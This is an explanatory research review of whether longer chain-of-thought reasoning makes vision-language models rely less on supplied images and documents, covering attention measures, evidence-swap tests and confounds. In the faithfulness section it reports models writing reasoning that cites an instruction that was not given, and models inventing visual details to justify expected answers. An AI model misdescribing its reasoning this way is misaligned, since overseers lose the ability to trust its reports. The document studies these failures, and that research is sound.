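# Does longer reasoning draw AI models away from the evidence they were given?

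## What would it mean for a model's reasoning to drift from the evidence?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer a question. The question often comes with material that should determine the answer, such as a photograph, a contract or a page of search results. Longer reasoning has made models much better at mathematics and programming, but since 2025 several research groups have reported that as the reasoning gets longer, the answer may depend less on the supplied material and more on what the model learned in training. This idea, which goes by names such as "visual forgetting" and "visual thinking drift", combines claims that need separate evidence.

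Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Once Correct, Still Wrong*. They showed Qwen3-VL-32B, a model that accepts images and text, a photograph of a chicken biryani topped with star anise. The model had to judge the statement that star anise is common in Middle Eastern cooking and is visible in this dish, which the answer key listed as True. When told to answer first and justify afterwards, the model answered True and cited the visible pods. When told to reason first, it again wrote that whole pods lay on top of the rice, but then considered where people usually cook with the spice, concluded that star anise belongs more to South and East Asian food, and answered False.

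The biryani example is imperfect because half of the statement is about cuisine, so a strict reader could reject it whatever the photograph shows, and the reasoning ran to only a paragraph. Reasoning before answering also did not hurt every model. Mousi and colleagues measured how often a model that had accepted a true statement also accepted a false one about the same picture. In Modern Standard Arabic, reasoning first raised this rate from 35% to 66% for one model and lowered it from 27% to 23% for another. The biryani case still illustrates drift, because the model read the picture correctly, wrote more text, and then answered from general knowledge.

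### Tokens, context and attention

A language model produces its output one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each new token, the model can draw on its context, which consists of the instructions, the user's question, the supplied material and the text it has written so far. The evidence is the part of the context that should determine the answer.

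The system cuts an image into small patches, and an encoder turns these into tokens that the model processes alongside words. A small object may get very few tokens. *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines a photograph in which the logo on the front of a car takes up only 21.

The model reads earlier tokens through attention. At each step it compares the current position with every earlier token and assigns each one a weight. The weights add up to one, and the model uses them to take a weighted average of the information stored at those tokens. It repeats this in many parallel units, called attention heads, and through many layers. In the standard design, later tokens cannot change what the model has stored at earlier ones. The stored evidence therefore stays the same as the reasoning grows, but later steps can give it less weight.

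To track this, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, added up the attention weights on all image tokens at each step and averaged the sum over the layers. This gives the image's attention share, a number between 0 and 1. The share can fall even if the model doesn't favor text tokens over image tokens, because every new token of reasoning takes up part of the same total. If an image takes up 1,000 tokens, the question takes up 50, and all tokens get equal weight, the image's share is 95%. After 3,000 tokens of reasoning, it is 25%, even though all tokens still get equal weight.

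*Look at Where You Think* (2026) gives a formula that separates this dilution from a real change in preference. Leaving aside a few tokens at the start of the context, the share for one head is

$$m_{\text{vis}} = \sigma(\Delta + \log n_{\text{img}} - \log n_{\text{text}}),$$

where $n_{\text{img}}$ and $n_{\text{text}}$ are the numbers of image and text tokens, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\Delta$ measures how strongly the head favors image tokens over text tokens. With $\Delta = 0$ the formula gives the figures in the example above. Dilution alone can make the logarithm of the share fall with a slope no steeper than −1 against the logarithm of the text length. Across 2,144 pieces of reasoning, with a median length of about 3,300 tokens, the measured slope was −1.09 for four heads that pick out the relevant part of an image. Most of the fall was therefore dilution.

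The share of attention on the evidence can also fall without the evidence losing influence. In Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), *Believing Is Seeing*, the evidence about an object reached the answer through a small set of heads in the second half of the network. The average share over all heads and layers could drop a lot while those few heads still carried the evidence to the answer.

### Reasoning models and priors

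Developers train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, to write a long chain of thought, the intermediate text between the question and the final answer. Reasoning length is the number of tokens in that text. Luo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Drifts*, set out in probabilities what the extra text changes. A model that answers a question $q$ about a video $v$ directly draws its answer $a$ from $p(a \mid q, v)$. A model that reasons first writes a chain $c$ and then answers, with probability

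$$p(c \mid q, v) \cdot p(a \mid c, q, v).$$

The video appears in both factors because it stays in the context, but it can now affect the answer by two routes. The model can describe the video in its chain and base the answer on that description, or the video can affect the answer directly while the chain stays fixed. If the direct route weakens, mistakes in the chain become harder to correct, but this does no harm when the chain already describes everything relevant correctly.

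A prior is what a model has learned in training, before it reads the evidence. Researchers also call it parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) separates evidence from prior with a picture of a blue strawberry and two questions. The model should use the picture to answer "What color is this strawberry here?" and its prior to answer "What color is a strawberry usually?"

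A model's prior knowledge can override what an image shows, even when the task is simply to count. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered familiar images, adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a fifth leg to a puma. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered ones, they averaged 17% on counting, and about 76% of their answers matched the original image instead. Newer models still make such errors. When Zhang and colleagues tested four commercial models from 2026 on an Audi logo redrawn with five rings, only 9 of 21 runs gave the right number. They chose that picture partly because their own base model failed on it, so the result is weak evidence of how common such errors are.

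Relying on a prior is often sensible. When a photograph is blurred, it helps to know what the objects in it usually look like, and Vankadaru and DuTell found that models weigh the clarity of the image against the strength of the prior. Relying on a prior becomes a fault when a model follows it despite clear evidence to the contrary.

Grounding is the degree to which the evidence determines a model's statements and answers. Drift is the weakening of grounding as reasoning gets longer. By this definition, many errors that come from priors are not drift. For example, the base model that Zhang and colleagues tested on the five-ring logo named the brand, counted "1, 2, 3, 4", and answered four in all ten runs. This was not drift, because its reasoning never contained a correct count. The model came closer to drift with a shoe that had four stripes. In one run, it wrote that it saw three stripes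 and that the brand normally has three, then raised the possibility that the image showed four, but concluded that there were three.

### Three claims that can come apart

Reports of drift tend to combine several statements in one sentence. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, write that with longer outputs models "drift away from image-grounded content and rely more on language priors", and they report more errors about the image as well. There are three claims here:

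- The evidence influences later steps of the reasoning less than earlier ones.
- Errors against the evidence become more frequent as the reasoning gets longer.
- Priors fill the gap that the evidence leaves.

Suppose a bookkeeper totals the invoices on a printed page by copying every figure correctly into a notebook and working from the notebook. If someone then swapped the page for another, her total would not change, so the page no longer influences her later steps. Her total is still right, and she has not relied on any prior expectation about the amounts.

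Suppose instead that she keeps going back to the page, but the job requires fifty readings rather than five, and she misreads one line. Her errors have increased with the length of the work, even though she still relies on the page as much as before and assumes nothing about what invoices usually contain. Or suppose she loses her place and writes down last month's total from memory, and this month's happens to be the same. Her answer is then correct even though she has used a prior in place of the page.

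In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) started a model's chain of thought with one false sentence about a picture, such as the wrong color for a wall, and let the model continue. They tested ten reasoning models and counted only questions that a model answered correctly without the false sentence. On everyday photographs, accuracy was 94% with a neutral sentence in the same position. With the false sentence, the models gave the right answer only 50% of the time and the false one 46% of the time. Models that accepted the false sentence still attended to the object it described, so lost attention does not explain the error. Prior expectations do not explain it well either, since the false color was generally about as plausible as the true one. The models relied instead on what was already in the chain. The experiment shows how a grounding error can persist, but it does not show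 that longer reasoning produces more of these errors, because the researchers planted the false sentence and did not vary the length of the reasoning.

Vo and colleagues found that, among reasoning models without tools, accuracy on the altered images rose with the number of reasoning tokens to a peak of around 40%, then fell. The share of answers that matched the usual fact fell throughout. In the longest reasoning, then, wrong answers became more common while answers from the prior became rarer. This is a correlation, and harder images may have led to longer reasoning. Varying the length while holding the question fixed is difficult in itself. Even so, the pattern makes it harder to treat a late error as proof that a prior took over.

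Reasoning can also drift from the evidence toward another part of the context. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) describes chains that move toward a mistaken belief the user has stated, while the model's description of the image stays accurate.

A model can also lose a correct answer partway through its reasoning without drifting from the evidence. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut off chains of thought after each step and made the model answer at once. They call it harmful overthinking when a model could have answered correctly at some earlier point but ends up wrong. In 4,842 such chains, most of the failures came from faulty logic or a new, incorrect reading of the image, and few came from arithmetic. The misreadings may be drift, but a logical slip made from correctly read facts is an ordinary reasoning error, and having the model look at the image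 again would not obviously help.

### Grounding and faithfulness

Researchers separately study whether a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer, a property they usually call faithfulness. The word causes confusion because researchers who study image errors also use it for agreement with the image. Mousi and colleagues, for example, call output that contradicts an image a "faithfulness hallucination". From here on, faithfulness means the relation between what the model writes and how it arrived at the answer, as distinct from grounding, which is the relation between what the model writes and the evidence.

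A model's answer can agree with the evidence while its reasoning misdescribes that evidence, and the reverse is also possible. Zhang and colleagues edited their base model's weights to make it count what a picture shows instead of substituting the typical number. When shown a five-ring logo, the edited model correctly answered five in six of seven runs. In all seven, however, its reasoning cited an instruction to trust direct observation, and the request contained no such instruction. The reasoning therefore misdescribed the context, although the "instruction" could be read as a loose reference to a real cause of the careful counting, the edit to the weights.

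Conversely, a model's reasoning could be faithful while its answer is ungrounded. The model might write "Audi logos have four rings, so the answer is four", and this might be exactly how it reached that answer.

For the same reason, phrases such as "looking at the image" are weak evidence that a model's reasoning is based on the image. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) reports that models can invent visual details in their reasoning to support the expected answer. In one case, the picture showed a chair floating in the air, and the model described it as "resting on its legs atop the rug". This reads like an observation, but it came from how chairs normally sit. To find out whether the picture affected the answer, a researcher has to change the picture or compare the answer with it.

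### Why it matters in practice

People increasingly give models material such as a patient's records, a scan, a lease or web search results, and expect answers based on it because a general answer is not good enough. Suppose a hospital letter sets a drug at half the usual dose because the patient's kidneys are failing. A model that reads the letter correctly, reasons at length about the drug and then reports the standard dose has failed to use the one detail it needed from the letter. The standard dose would be right for most patients, so a test made up of typical cases could miss the problem entirely.

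The same problem arises with search results. A model's expectations come from training data that ends at some date, and users often ask for a search because something may have changed since then. If a new page contradicts what the model expects, the user needs an answer based on the page, however many reasoning steps the model takes after reading it.

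## How can researchers tell whether longer reasoning is the cause?

The simplest test for drift is to give a model many questions and plot its accuracy against reasoning length. Accuracy usually falls as reasoning gets longer. In *U-Space* (2026), which pooled three models, the median reasoning chain for wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median for right answers, depending on the benchmark. This is weak evidence about the effect of length, because models write more on hard questions and also get more of them wrong.

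Suppose a model writes 500 tokens on each easy question and gets 90% of them right, and writes 4,000 tokens on each hard question and gets 50% right. A plot of its accuracy against length falls by 40 points. If length has no effect, the model would still get 50% of the hard questions right with only 500 tokens, and difficulty accounts for the whole drop. The plot would look the same if longer reasoning helped and the model would have gotten only 30% of the hard questions right with 500 tokens.

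This difficulty confound varies with the type of question. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) reports that wrong answers generally came with longer chains on image benchmarks that demand reasoning, but that length had no clear relation to accuracy on benchmarks that mainly test perception. A relation between length and accuracy on a mixed set of image questions may therefore come mostly from the questions that need reasoning.

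### Asking for more or less reasoning

One way to avoid the confound is to run every question at every reasoning length. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) use a version of this method, which they call the "controlled" setup, in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. For Claude and open-weight models, they put a token budget in the prompt, with a keyword such as "think harder" or "ultrathink" and the instruction "YOU MUST USE ALL OF YOUR THINKING TOKENS". For OpenAI's reasoning models, they used the low, medium and high effort settings. Each point on their graphs averages results for the same questions under one budget, so the longer budgets don't have a larger share of hard questions.

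Asking a model to reason for longer is an imperfect test because the request may change more than the length. A model told to use 16,000 tokens on a trivial question may look for complications because the prompt implies that there are some. Gema and colleagues also tested a "cautioned" prompt, which told models that they didn't need to use the whole budget. On one counting task, Claude Opus 4 lost less accuracy with this prompt. That could be because it wrote less, or because the prompt gave it less reason to look for complications.

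Models also follow budgets loosely. Gema and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the budget they requested and the length they got. Sorting the answers by actual length brings the confound back, because how far each answer exceeds or undershoots its budget depends on the model and the question. Bogdan ran into this problem in *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), which used questions that have no settled answer. Bogdan assigned each response at random to one of five conditions, from no reasoning to about fifteen steps or an unlimited number. Comparing responses by the number of steps they actually contained gave an effect with the opposite sign to the one found by comparing the assigned conditions.

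The usual remedy is to use the assigned length as an instrument, counting only the variation in length that the random assignment produced. If a larger budget lengthens the average chain by 600 tokens and lowers accuracy by 3 points, the estimated loss is 5 points per 1,000 tokens, even if the model followed the instruction unevenly. In Bogdan's data, this method restored the original sign. But it assumes that the instruction affects accuracy only through length, which is doubtful when a prompt emphatically tells the model to keep thinking.

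### Forcing more or less reasoning

A researcher can also intervene while the model is writing. Liu and colleagues did this in three ways with models that reason about images. One way was to set a hard limit on the number of tokens, which shortens the reasoning but can cut off a calculation before it is finished. Another was to let a model write up to 4,096 tokens, stop it, and append the word "Wait" so that it continued.

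Appending "Wait" makes a model reason for longer, but it can also lead the model to doubt what it has written, because in ordinary text the word often comes just before someone corrects a mistake. If accuracy then falls, the cause may be that doubt rather than the added length. Results with this method conflict. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which appending "Wait" improved accuracy and others in which it helped at first and then did harm.

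Liu and colleagues' third method, latent state steering, changes the model's internal activity and leaves the text alone. They sorted a model's responses into long and short chains and recorded the hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer. For each layer $\ell$ they averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each chain, and then over all the long chains and all the short ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and they added a multiple of it to the hidden states while the model generated its answer:

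$$d^{\ell} = S^{\ell}_{\text{long}} - S^{\ell}_{\text{short}}, \qquad S^{\ell}_{\text{steered}} = S^{\ell} + \alpha\, d^{\ell}.$$

The number $\alpha$ ranged from −0.15 to 0.15, and larger values produced longer reasoning chains. Researchers can then test the same question at many lengths without changing the prompt.

Question difficulty can still be a confound here because it may have shaped the direction $d^{\ell}$. Liu and colleagues sorted the responses by token count and don't describe matching long and short chains on the same question. If the long chains came mostly from hard questions, $d^{\ell}$ also contains whatever distinguishes hard questions from easy ones, perhaps including signs of uncertainty or of a failed attempt. Adding it could then make a model both wordier and less accurate, even if the extra words didn't cause the errors. The chains were also fairly short, up to about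 600 tokens on reasoning tasks and 300 on perception tasks, so the experiment is weak evidence about chains of many thousands of tokens.

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of length is to add text with no bearing on the question. *U-Space* obtained a model's answer with an empty reasoning block, then filled the block with longer and longer stretches of counting while keeping the question and answer fixed. The experiment tested measures of uncertainty, some of which rose simply because they added up values over more tokens. Research on drift could use the same control. If counting weakened an image's influence as much as real reasoning did, length alone would explain the loss; otherwise, the content of the reasoning would matter. But filler is unlike anything a model normally writes, so finding that it has no effect would not rule out an effect from ordinary reasoning.

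### Early answering

Researchers can test several lengths of a single chain of reasoning by cutting it short at different points and making the model answer at once, a method called early answering. Tian and colleagues cut at commas, periods and line breaks. Caldarella and colleagues cut at every line break and appended a fixed ending that began "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem." Since the question is the same and the shorter text is the beginning of the longer one, neither the question's difficulty nor a different approach to solving it can explain a change in the answer. Researchers can also use early answering to find the step at which the model lost a correct answer.

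The losses are harder to count. Tian and colleagues call an error recoverable if the model gave the right answer at any earlier stop, which they acknowledge is a loose measure. A model that knows nothing about a four-option question and guesses independently at each of five stops will hit the right answer at least once 76% of the time, and most of its final errors will look recoverable. Real guesses are not independent, so the measure overcounts by less than this, but the overcount grows with the number of stops.

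Caldarella and colleagues' "optimal length" has a related problem. It stops each chain at the first point where the answer is correct, which requires knowing the correct answer. Because the end of the chain is one of the possible stopping points, this method can never score below the full chain, even if the answers change at random. Caldarella and colleagues argue that chance alone doesn't explain the lost answers, because guessing should produce more of them on multiple-choice questions, where a lucky guess is more likely. They instead found losses in 11% of multiple-choice cases and 24% of free-form ones. This is a reasonable argument against blind guessing, but a model could still switch between two plausible answers.

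Average accuracy at each fixed point in the chain is a better measure, because it reflects both the correct answers the model loses as it keeps reasoning and those it gains. Tian and colleagues also report this measure, and the result is much less dramatic than the count of recoverable errors. But the start of a long chain is not equivalent to a short chain. A 500-token chain might go straight to the relevant detail, whereas the first 500 tokens of a 4,000-token chain may only restate the problem.

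### Comparing several attempts at one question

Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same question yields chains of reasoning of different lengths. In their "natural" setup, Gema and colleagues did not mention reasoning budgets. They drew five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest reasoning, and averaged accuracy across questions at each rank. Every question appears once at each rank, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain differences in accuracy between ranks.

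Feng and colleagues did much the same with ten models and 16 chains per question. If $L_{ij}$ is the length of chain $j$ on question $i$, and $C_{ij}$ is 1 when its answer is right and 0 otherwise, they correlated

$$L_{ij} - \bar{L}_i \quad \text{with} \quad C_{ij} - \bar{C}_i,$$

where the bars denote averages over the chains for one question. Questions that a model always or never solves drop out, since they contain no information about what separates success from failure. For most models, the longer chains were still the less accurate ones. Difficulty therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the downward slope.

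An early mistake can also make a model reason for longer, so a link between length and errors doesn't show that length caused the errors. Suppose a model reads a contract and copies down the wrong start date in the second sentence of its reasoning. The later dates no longer fit, and it writes 3,000 tokens trying to reconcile them before it gives a wrong answer. In another run, it copies the date correctly and finishes in 400 tokens. Comparing the runs by length would link the error to long reasoning, even though the model made the mistake near the start.

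There is some evidence that wrong responses often go wrong early. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 responses per problem and found that longer responses to the same problem were less accurate. It then restarted models from the opening parts of their chains. For most wrong responses, the first 20% of the text was enough to lower the chance of success substantially. The link between length and accuracy also depends on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that unusually long chains were a sign of lower accuracy for DeepSeek-R1, but Qwen3-30B-Thinking was nearly as accurate in the longest tenth of its chains as at its best.

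Gema and colleagues tested nine models on one set of logic puzzles in two ways. When they asked for more reasoning, accuracy rose for four of the models. When they let the models decide how long to reason, longer attempts were less accurate for all nine. They suggest that models explore in a less focused way when they set their own reasoning length. Reverse causation, in which attempts run longer because they are going badly, would produce the same pattern, and I think it is at least as likely.

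Feng and colleagues tested how a failed attempt affects the text that follows. They took chains that had ended in wrong answers, deleted a branch of reasoning that the model had abandoned, and let the model continue from there. For DeepSeek-R1, deleting the last such branch raised the success rate from 10% to 24%. Part of this gain is probably a selection effect, since rerunning any stretch of a chain known to have failed should help a little. A comparison using gpt-oss-120b better separates the effect of content from that of length. The model succeeded 28% of the time with the first failed branch in place, 36% with it removed, and 30% with a short summary in its place, so the summary did nearly as much harm as the full text.

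Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, compared pairs of attempts at the same question. One attempt was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, and both followed the same plan, as judged by another language model. For Qwen3-4B, the raw correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25, but it fell to about zero within these pairs. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer attempt was only half a percentage point less accurate on a set of mathematics problems. This suggests that extra words are nearly harmless when the approach stays the same. The result is less reassuring about drift from the given evidence, because matching on the plan hides any harm that longer reasoning does by leading a model to abandon a good plan, and short mathematics problems contain little evidence that a model could drift from.

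### Reasoning models and their base models

Some studies compare a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. Liu and colleagues compared eight reasoning models with their base models and found that the reasoning models made more errors about images. But the models differ in their weights as well as in how much they write, so longer reasoning may not be the cause. Training on mathematics, for example, might damage a model's perception even if the model wrote no reasoning.

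Caldarella and colleagues tested the base model, the reasoning model when forced to answer immediately, and the reasoning model with its full chain. This can separate the effect of training from the effect of writing out the reasoning. Suppose the scores are 70%, 64% and 67%. Training lowered the score by 6 points, and writing out the reasoning raised it by 3. Comparing only the first and last scores would wrongly suggest that reasoning lowered the score by 3 points. The middle score should be treated with some caution, since a model trained to reason may do badly without reasoning simply because the format is unfamiliar.

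### Measuring the influence of the evidence

All of these designs measure whether answers get worse, but not whether the evidence loses influence. Researchers most often measure influence by the share of attention that goes to the evidence, because it is easy to record. This measure is unreliable because the share can fall just because longer reasoning adds more tokens, and averaging across attention heads can hide the heads that use the evidence.

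An evidence-swap test comes closer to measuring influence. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ReMAP*, had a model reason about an image and saved the text. They then fed the same text back to the model, word for word, with the image either blank or cut into patches and shuffled. At each position $t$ they compared $p_t$, the model's probabilities for the next token with the real image, with $\tilde{p}_t$, the probabilities with the altered one:

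$$f_t = \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max p_t \neq \arg\max \tilde{p}_t\right], \qquad d_t = \mathrm{JS}(p_t, \tilde{p}_t).$$

The first quantity is 1 if the most likely token changes and 0 otherwise. The second, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, so it also detects smaller shifts. Because the text is identical in both runs, any difference must come directly from the image.

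The test deliberately leaves out the indirect route, in which the image affects later tokens through text the model has already written. If the chain already contains "the ball is red", the model can go on to write "red" whatever the image now shows. Later tokens may also be easier to predict from the text because they repeat earlier conclusions. Researchers could control for this by comparing the same kind of token, such as the final answer, after short and long chains. Jiang and colleagues measured position within a chain, which is related to total length but not the same.

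Jiang and colleagues also note that their two statistics measure how much the image influences the model's answer, but not in which direction. Replacing the image with a blank one can show that the picture mattered, but not that it pushed the model toward the truth. Swapping in a picture of a blue ball would be more informative, because the researcher could check whether the model changed its answer to "blue".

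With long texts, researchers can ask a model to report a particular detail from a document, either immediately after reading it or after reasoning first. If the model does worse after reasoning, the detail has become harder to retrieve. A third condition, which replaces the reasoning with irrelevant filler of the same length, would show whether the added distance alone could cause the drop. The test can still miss a problem, because the question tells the model what to look for. A model might retrieve a date in a contract when asked, but never consult it while reasoning about the contract.

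None of these measures shows by itself that models are relying on their priors in place of the evidence. To show that, researchers need evidence that points to a different answer from the one a model would give from its priors alone, such as the altered logos that Vo and colleagues used. They also need to count how often each wrong answer appears at each reasoning length.

| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
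|---|---|---|
| Plain plot of accuracy against length | Whether long chains go with errors | Whether length or difficulty causes the errors |
| Requested budget or effort setting | The effect of asking for more reasoning on the same questions | Whether the length or the wording of the request matters |
| Hard token limit | How accuracy changes when reasoning has to stop | Whether a complete short chain would do as badly |
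| Appending "Wait" | The effect of making a model continue | The effect of length without an invitation to doubt |
| Steering hidden states | The effect of a "longer reasoning" direction with the prompt unchanged | Whether that direction changes only length |
| Irrelevant filler | The effect of added tokens alone | The effect of real reasoning |
| Early answering | Where in a chain the answer changes | Why it changes, or how a planned short chain would do |
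| Ranking attempts at one question | Whether longer attempts fail more often at equal difficulty | Whether length causes failure or failure causes length |
| Pairs that share a plan | Whether extra words matter when the approach is the same | Harm that comes from changing the plan |
| Reasoning model against base model | The combined effect of training and reasoning | The effect of length alone |
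| Attention share | How much weight the evidence receives | Whether the evidence affects the output |
| Evidence swap with fixed text | The direct influence of the evidence on the next token | Influence through text already written, or whether the answer is right |
| Retrieval before and after reasoning | Whether a fact is still accessible on request | Whether the model uses the fact unprompted |

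## Does an image influence the model less as its reasoning goes on?

Papers on image reasoning often present the image's fading influence as an established fact. *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) defines visual forgetting as a reliance on the image that "progressively decays as reasoning chains lengthen". *Remember-R1* (2026) says more cautiously that dependence on the image "may gradually weaken". Most of the evidence for these claims comes from attention measurements. Two experiments that scrambled or removed the image are more informative. They suggest that the image loses most of its direct influence on the next word, at least in the open models tested. Its influence on the final answer may last longer.

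### Attention to the image

In March 2025, Sun, Sun and colleagues published an early measurement of attention to an image during reasoning, in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*. They studied QVQ-72B-Preview, an open reasoning model with 72 billion parameters. An eighth of the way through its response, the model still attended strongly to the image. After that, the image's share of attention fell, though unevenly across layers. In the few responses for which they mapped attention token by token, attention to the image had largely faded after about the first 20% of the text.

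In May 2025, Liu and colleagues compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The reasoning model gave less attention to the image, especially in deeper layers, and more to the instructions. This difference could come from training and is weak evidence about length, so they also steered a model toward longer reasoning about whether a picture contained a gray wall. Attention to the image fell and attention to the instructions rose, mostly toward the end of the user's question. Dilution by extra tokens would have lowered both shares, so something else must also have contributed, possibly the steering itself. The steering comparison used a single example, all the models in the study were derived from Qwen2.5-VL and had 3 or 7 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues describe their conclusions as observational.

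Tian and colleagues (September 2025) plotted the image's share of attention at each step for Vision-R1, another reasoning model, on one problem picked at random from a set of mathematics questions with diagrams. The share fell to almost nothing. They then interrupted the reasoning at four roughly evenly spaced points and inserted either the image again or a sentence such as "I have to look back". Attention to the image jumped immediately in both cases. Some of the jump from reinserting the image is automatic, because it adds image tokens, but the sentence adds none. At least in this example, text inserted into the model's reasoning could still direct attention back to the image late in the chain.

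Newer models show the same decline. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mapped attention in Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking and three Qwen3 models with 8 or 30 billion parameters. As the models worked through mathematics problems, more and more of their attention went to their own reasoning and less to the image. *SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen2.5-VL as it compared two nearly identical pictures. In the early layers, the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's question, drew much of the attention away from the pictures. Their share then fell further as the reasoning went on.

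The decline appears in models of many sizes, but most of these studies show it in plots of one or a few responses. *Look at Where You Think*, which reports the largest measurement, attributes most of the decline to dilution. None of this work covers the leading commercial models, because outsiders can't record their attention weights.

### Remarks about the image

Jin and colleagues also divided each chain of thought into ten parts with equal numbers of tokens and had GPT-4.1 label each part for two kinds of remark. Visual reflection reconsiders the picture, as in "Let me double-check the image", and verbal reflection reconsiders the argument, as in "Wait, my earlier assumption might be wrong". On MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with pictures, visual reflection declined steadily through the chain, while verbal reflection rose, peaked about midway and then fell.

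Part of the decline probably comes from how visual reflection is defined. Under the labeling instructions, it also includes plain description, such as "There seems to be a red circle next to the box". A model that describes a diagram first and calculates afterwards would therefore show falling visual reflection even if it never needed to check the diagram again. People often solve geometry problems in the same order. The decline also starts from a fairly high level, since QVQ-72B-Preview made more remarks of both kinds than Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which is not a reasoning model.

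In a second experiment, Jin and colleagues covered crucial parts of the pictures with a mosaic. Both kinds of remark became more common, so the change to the pictures clearly affected the text. But the models still rarely declined to answer, even when the information they needed was missing. The number of remarks about an image is therefore a poor measure of how much the image affects the answer. The remarks may themselves increase attention to the image, since Tian and colleagues raised it just by inserting one. If so, attention could fall late in a chain partly because the models write fewer remarks there.

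### Does low attention mean low influence?

*Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) found no statistically significant drop in the image's share of attention when a model hallucinated, meaning that it described things that weren't in the picture. Such a drop might be expected if attention measures an image's influence. The paper compared 1,000 outputs that contained hallucinations with 1,000 that were faithful to the image, averaging the attention share over all layers and heads. The two groups largely overlapped, both at a single position in the text and over the 32 most recent positions. The model was LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters that doesn't write long reasoning.

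Some heads were more informative than the average. Yu and colleagues scored each output by how much its heads attended to the system prompt, giving more weight to the heads that best separated hallucinated outputs from faithful ones. A randomly chosen hallucinated output scored higher than a randomly chosen faithful one 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They set the weights using the same 2,000 outputs, so the score would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. Still, the result fits Vankadaru and DuTell's finding that a few heads can carry the evidence about an object while the average provides little.

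A month earlier, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had linked low attention to hallucination in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, mostly using the same 7-billion-parameter model. They had models write long responses about everyday photographs and recorded the image's share of attention at each token. In several models, the share fell as the text got longer. Hallucinated tokens appeared mostly late in the text and where the image's share was low. Hallucinations were markedly more common among the 30% of tokens with the lowest shares than among the rest.

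The two results are compatible because Yu and colleagues compare whole outputs, with one figure for each, while Li and colleagues compare individual tokens. If a description names nine real objects and one imaginary one, a single figure for the output could miss a drop in attention at the one wrong word.

But the link that Li and colleagues found could also come from position alone. Suppose a model names the obvious objects first and then starts guessing, so that 5% of the objects in the first half of its description are imaginary and 25% of those in the second half are. Attention to the image is also lower in the second half because there is more text by then. Low-attention words would then be wrong about five times as often as high-attention ones, even if attention had no effect. A better test would compare attention to the image for real and imaginary objects at the same position in the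 text.

Neither study settles whether attention measures influence. Yu and colleagues' result counts against the idea that hallucinations come from a general shortage of attention to the image. But a model may also hallucinate because it misread the picture, in which case attention could be equal in both groups and still be a good measure of influence. Lv and colleagues give a stronger reason to doubt that attention measures influence. They found cases in which a model attended to the correct region of a picture and still described it wrongly.

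How attention is distributed across the image may matter more than the total. Li and colleagues found that attention was more scattered for hallucinated tokens than for real ones. In Yu and colleagues' data, a score that combined scattered attention with attention to the system prompt separated the two groups about as well as attention to the system prompt alone. Most studies of visual forgetting report the total share of attention on the image, which is weak evidence either way about how much the image influences the model.

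### Scrambling the image

Jiang and colleagues report the results of their evidence-swap test in an appendix to their October 2026 paper, which is mainly about a remedy. They analyzed 697 chains of reasoning, one per question, from a single model, an adapted version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows how often the most likely next token changed when they shuffled the image patches.

| Questions | Chains | Tokens changed in the first eighth | Tokens changed in the last eighth |
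|---|---|---|---|
| V\*Bench (small details in large photographs) | 189 | 15.43% | 2.36% |
| BLINK (varied visual tasks) | 254 | 13.27% | 2.45% |
| MuirBench (several images per question) | 254 | 7.43% | 1.96% |
| All | 697 | 11.73% | 2.25% |

In a chain of 400 tokens, scrambling would change about six of the first 50 tokens and one of the last 50. Blank images gave nearly the same result, with the rate of changed tokens falling from 14.82% to 2.50%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence fell from 0.0320 to 0.0039. The decline also appears within individual chains, so harder questions can't explain it. From the first quarter of a chain to the last, the rate of changed tokens fell by an average of 8.0 percentage points (95% interval 7.2 to 8.8).

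This test also captures influence that attention shares don't measure. The information a model stores for each word of its reasoning can include image details that the word doesn't mention, and the model can use those details to produce later words without attending to the image. Jiang and colleagues ran the whole text again with the scrambled images, so these stored details changed too. The image's influence still fell by about four-fifths.

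The main weakness is that late tokens often restate earlier conclusions, so some of the fall in the image's influence would occur even in a model that used the image well.

Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the images made the words the model had written more likely. The model wrote those words with the real images in view, so scrambling the images might make them less likely. On average, scrambling lowered their log probability by 0.021, a drop of about 2% in probability. But the 95% interval ran from a fall of 0.045 to a rise of 0.003, so there may have been no effect. The change on V\*Bench also had the opposite sign from the change on the other two sets.

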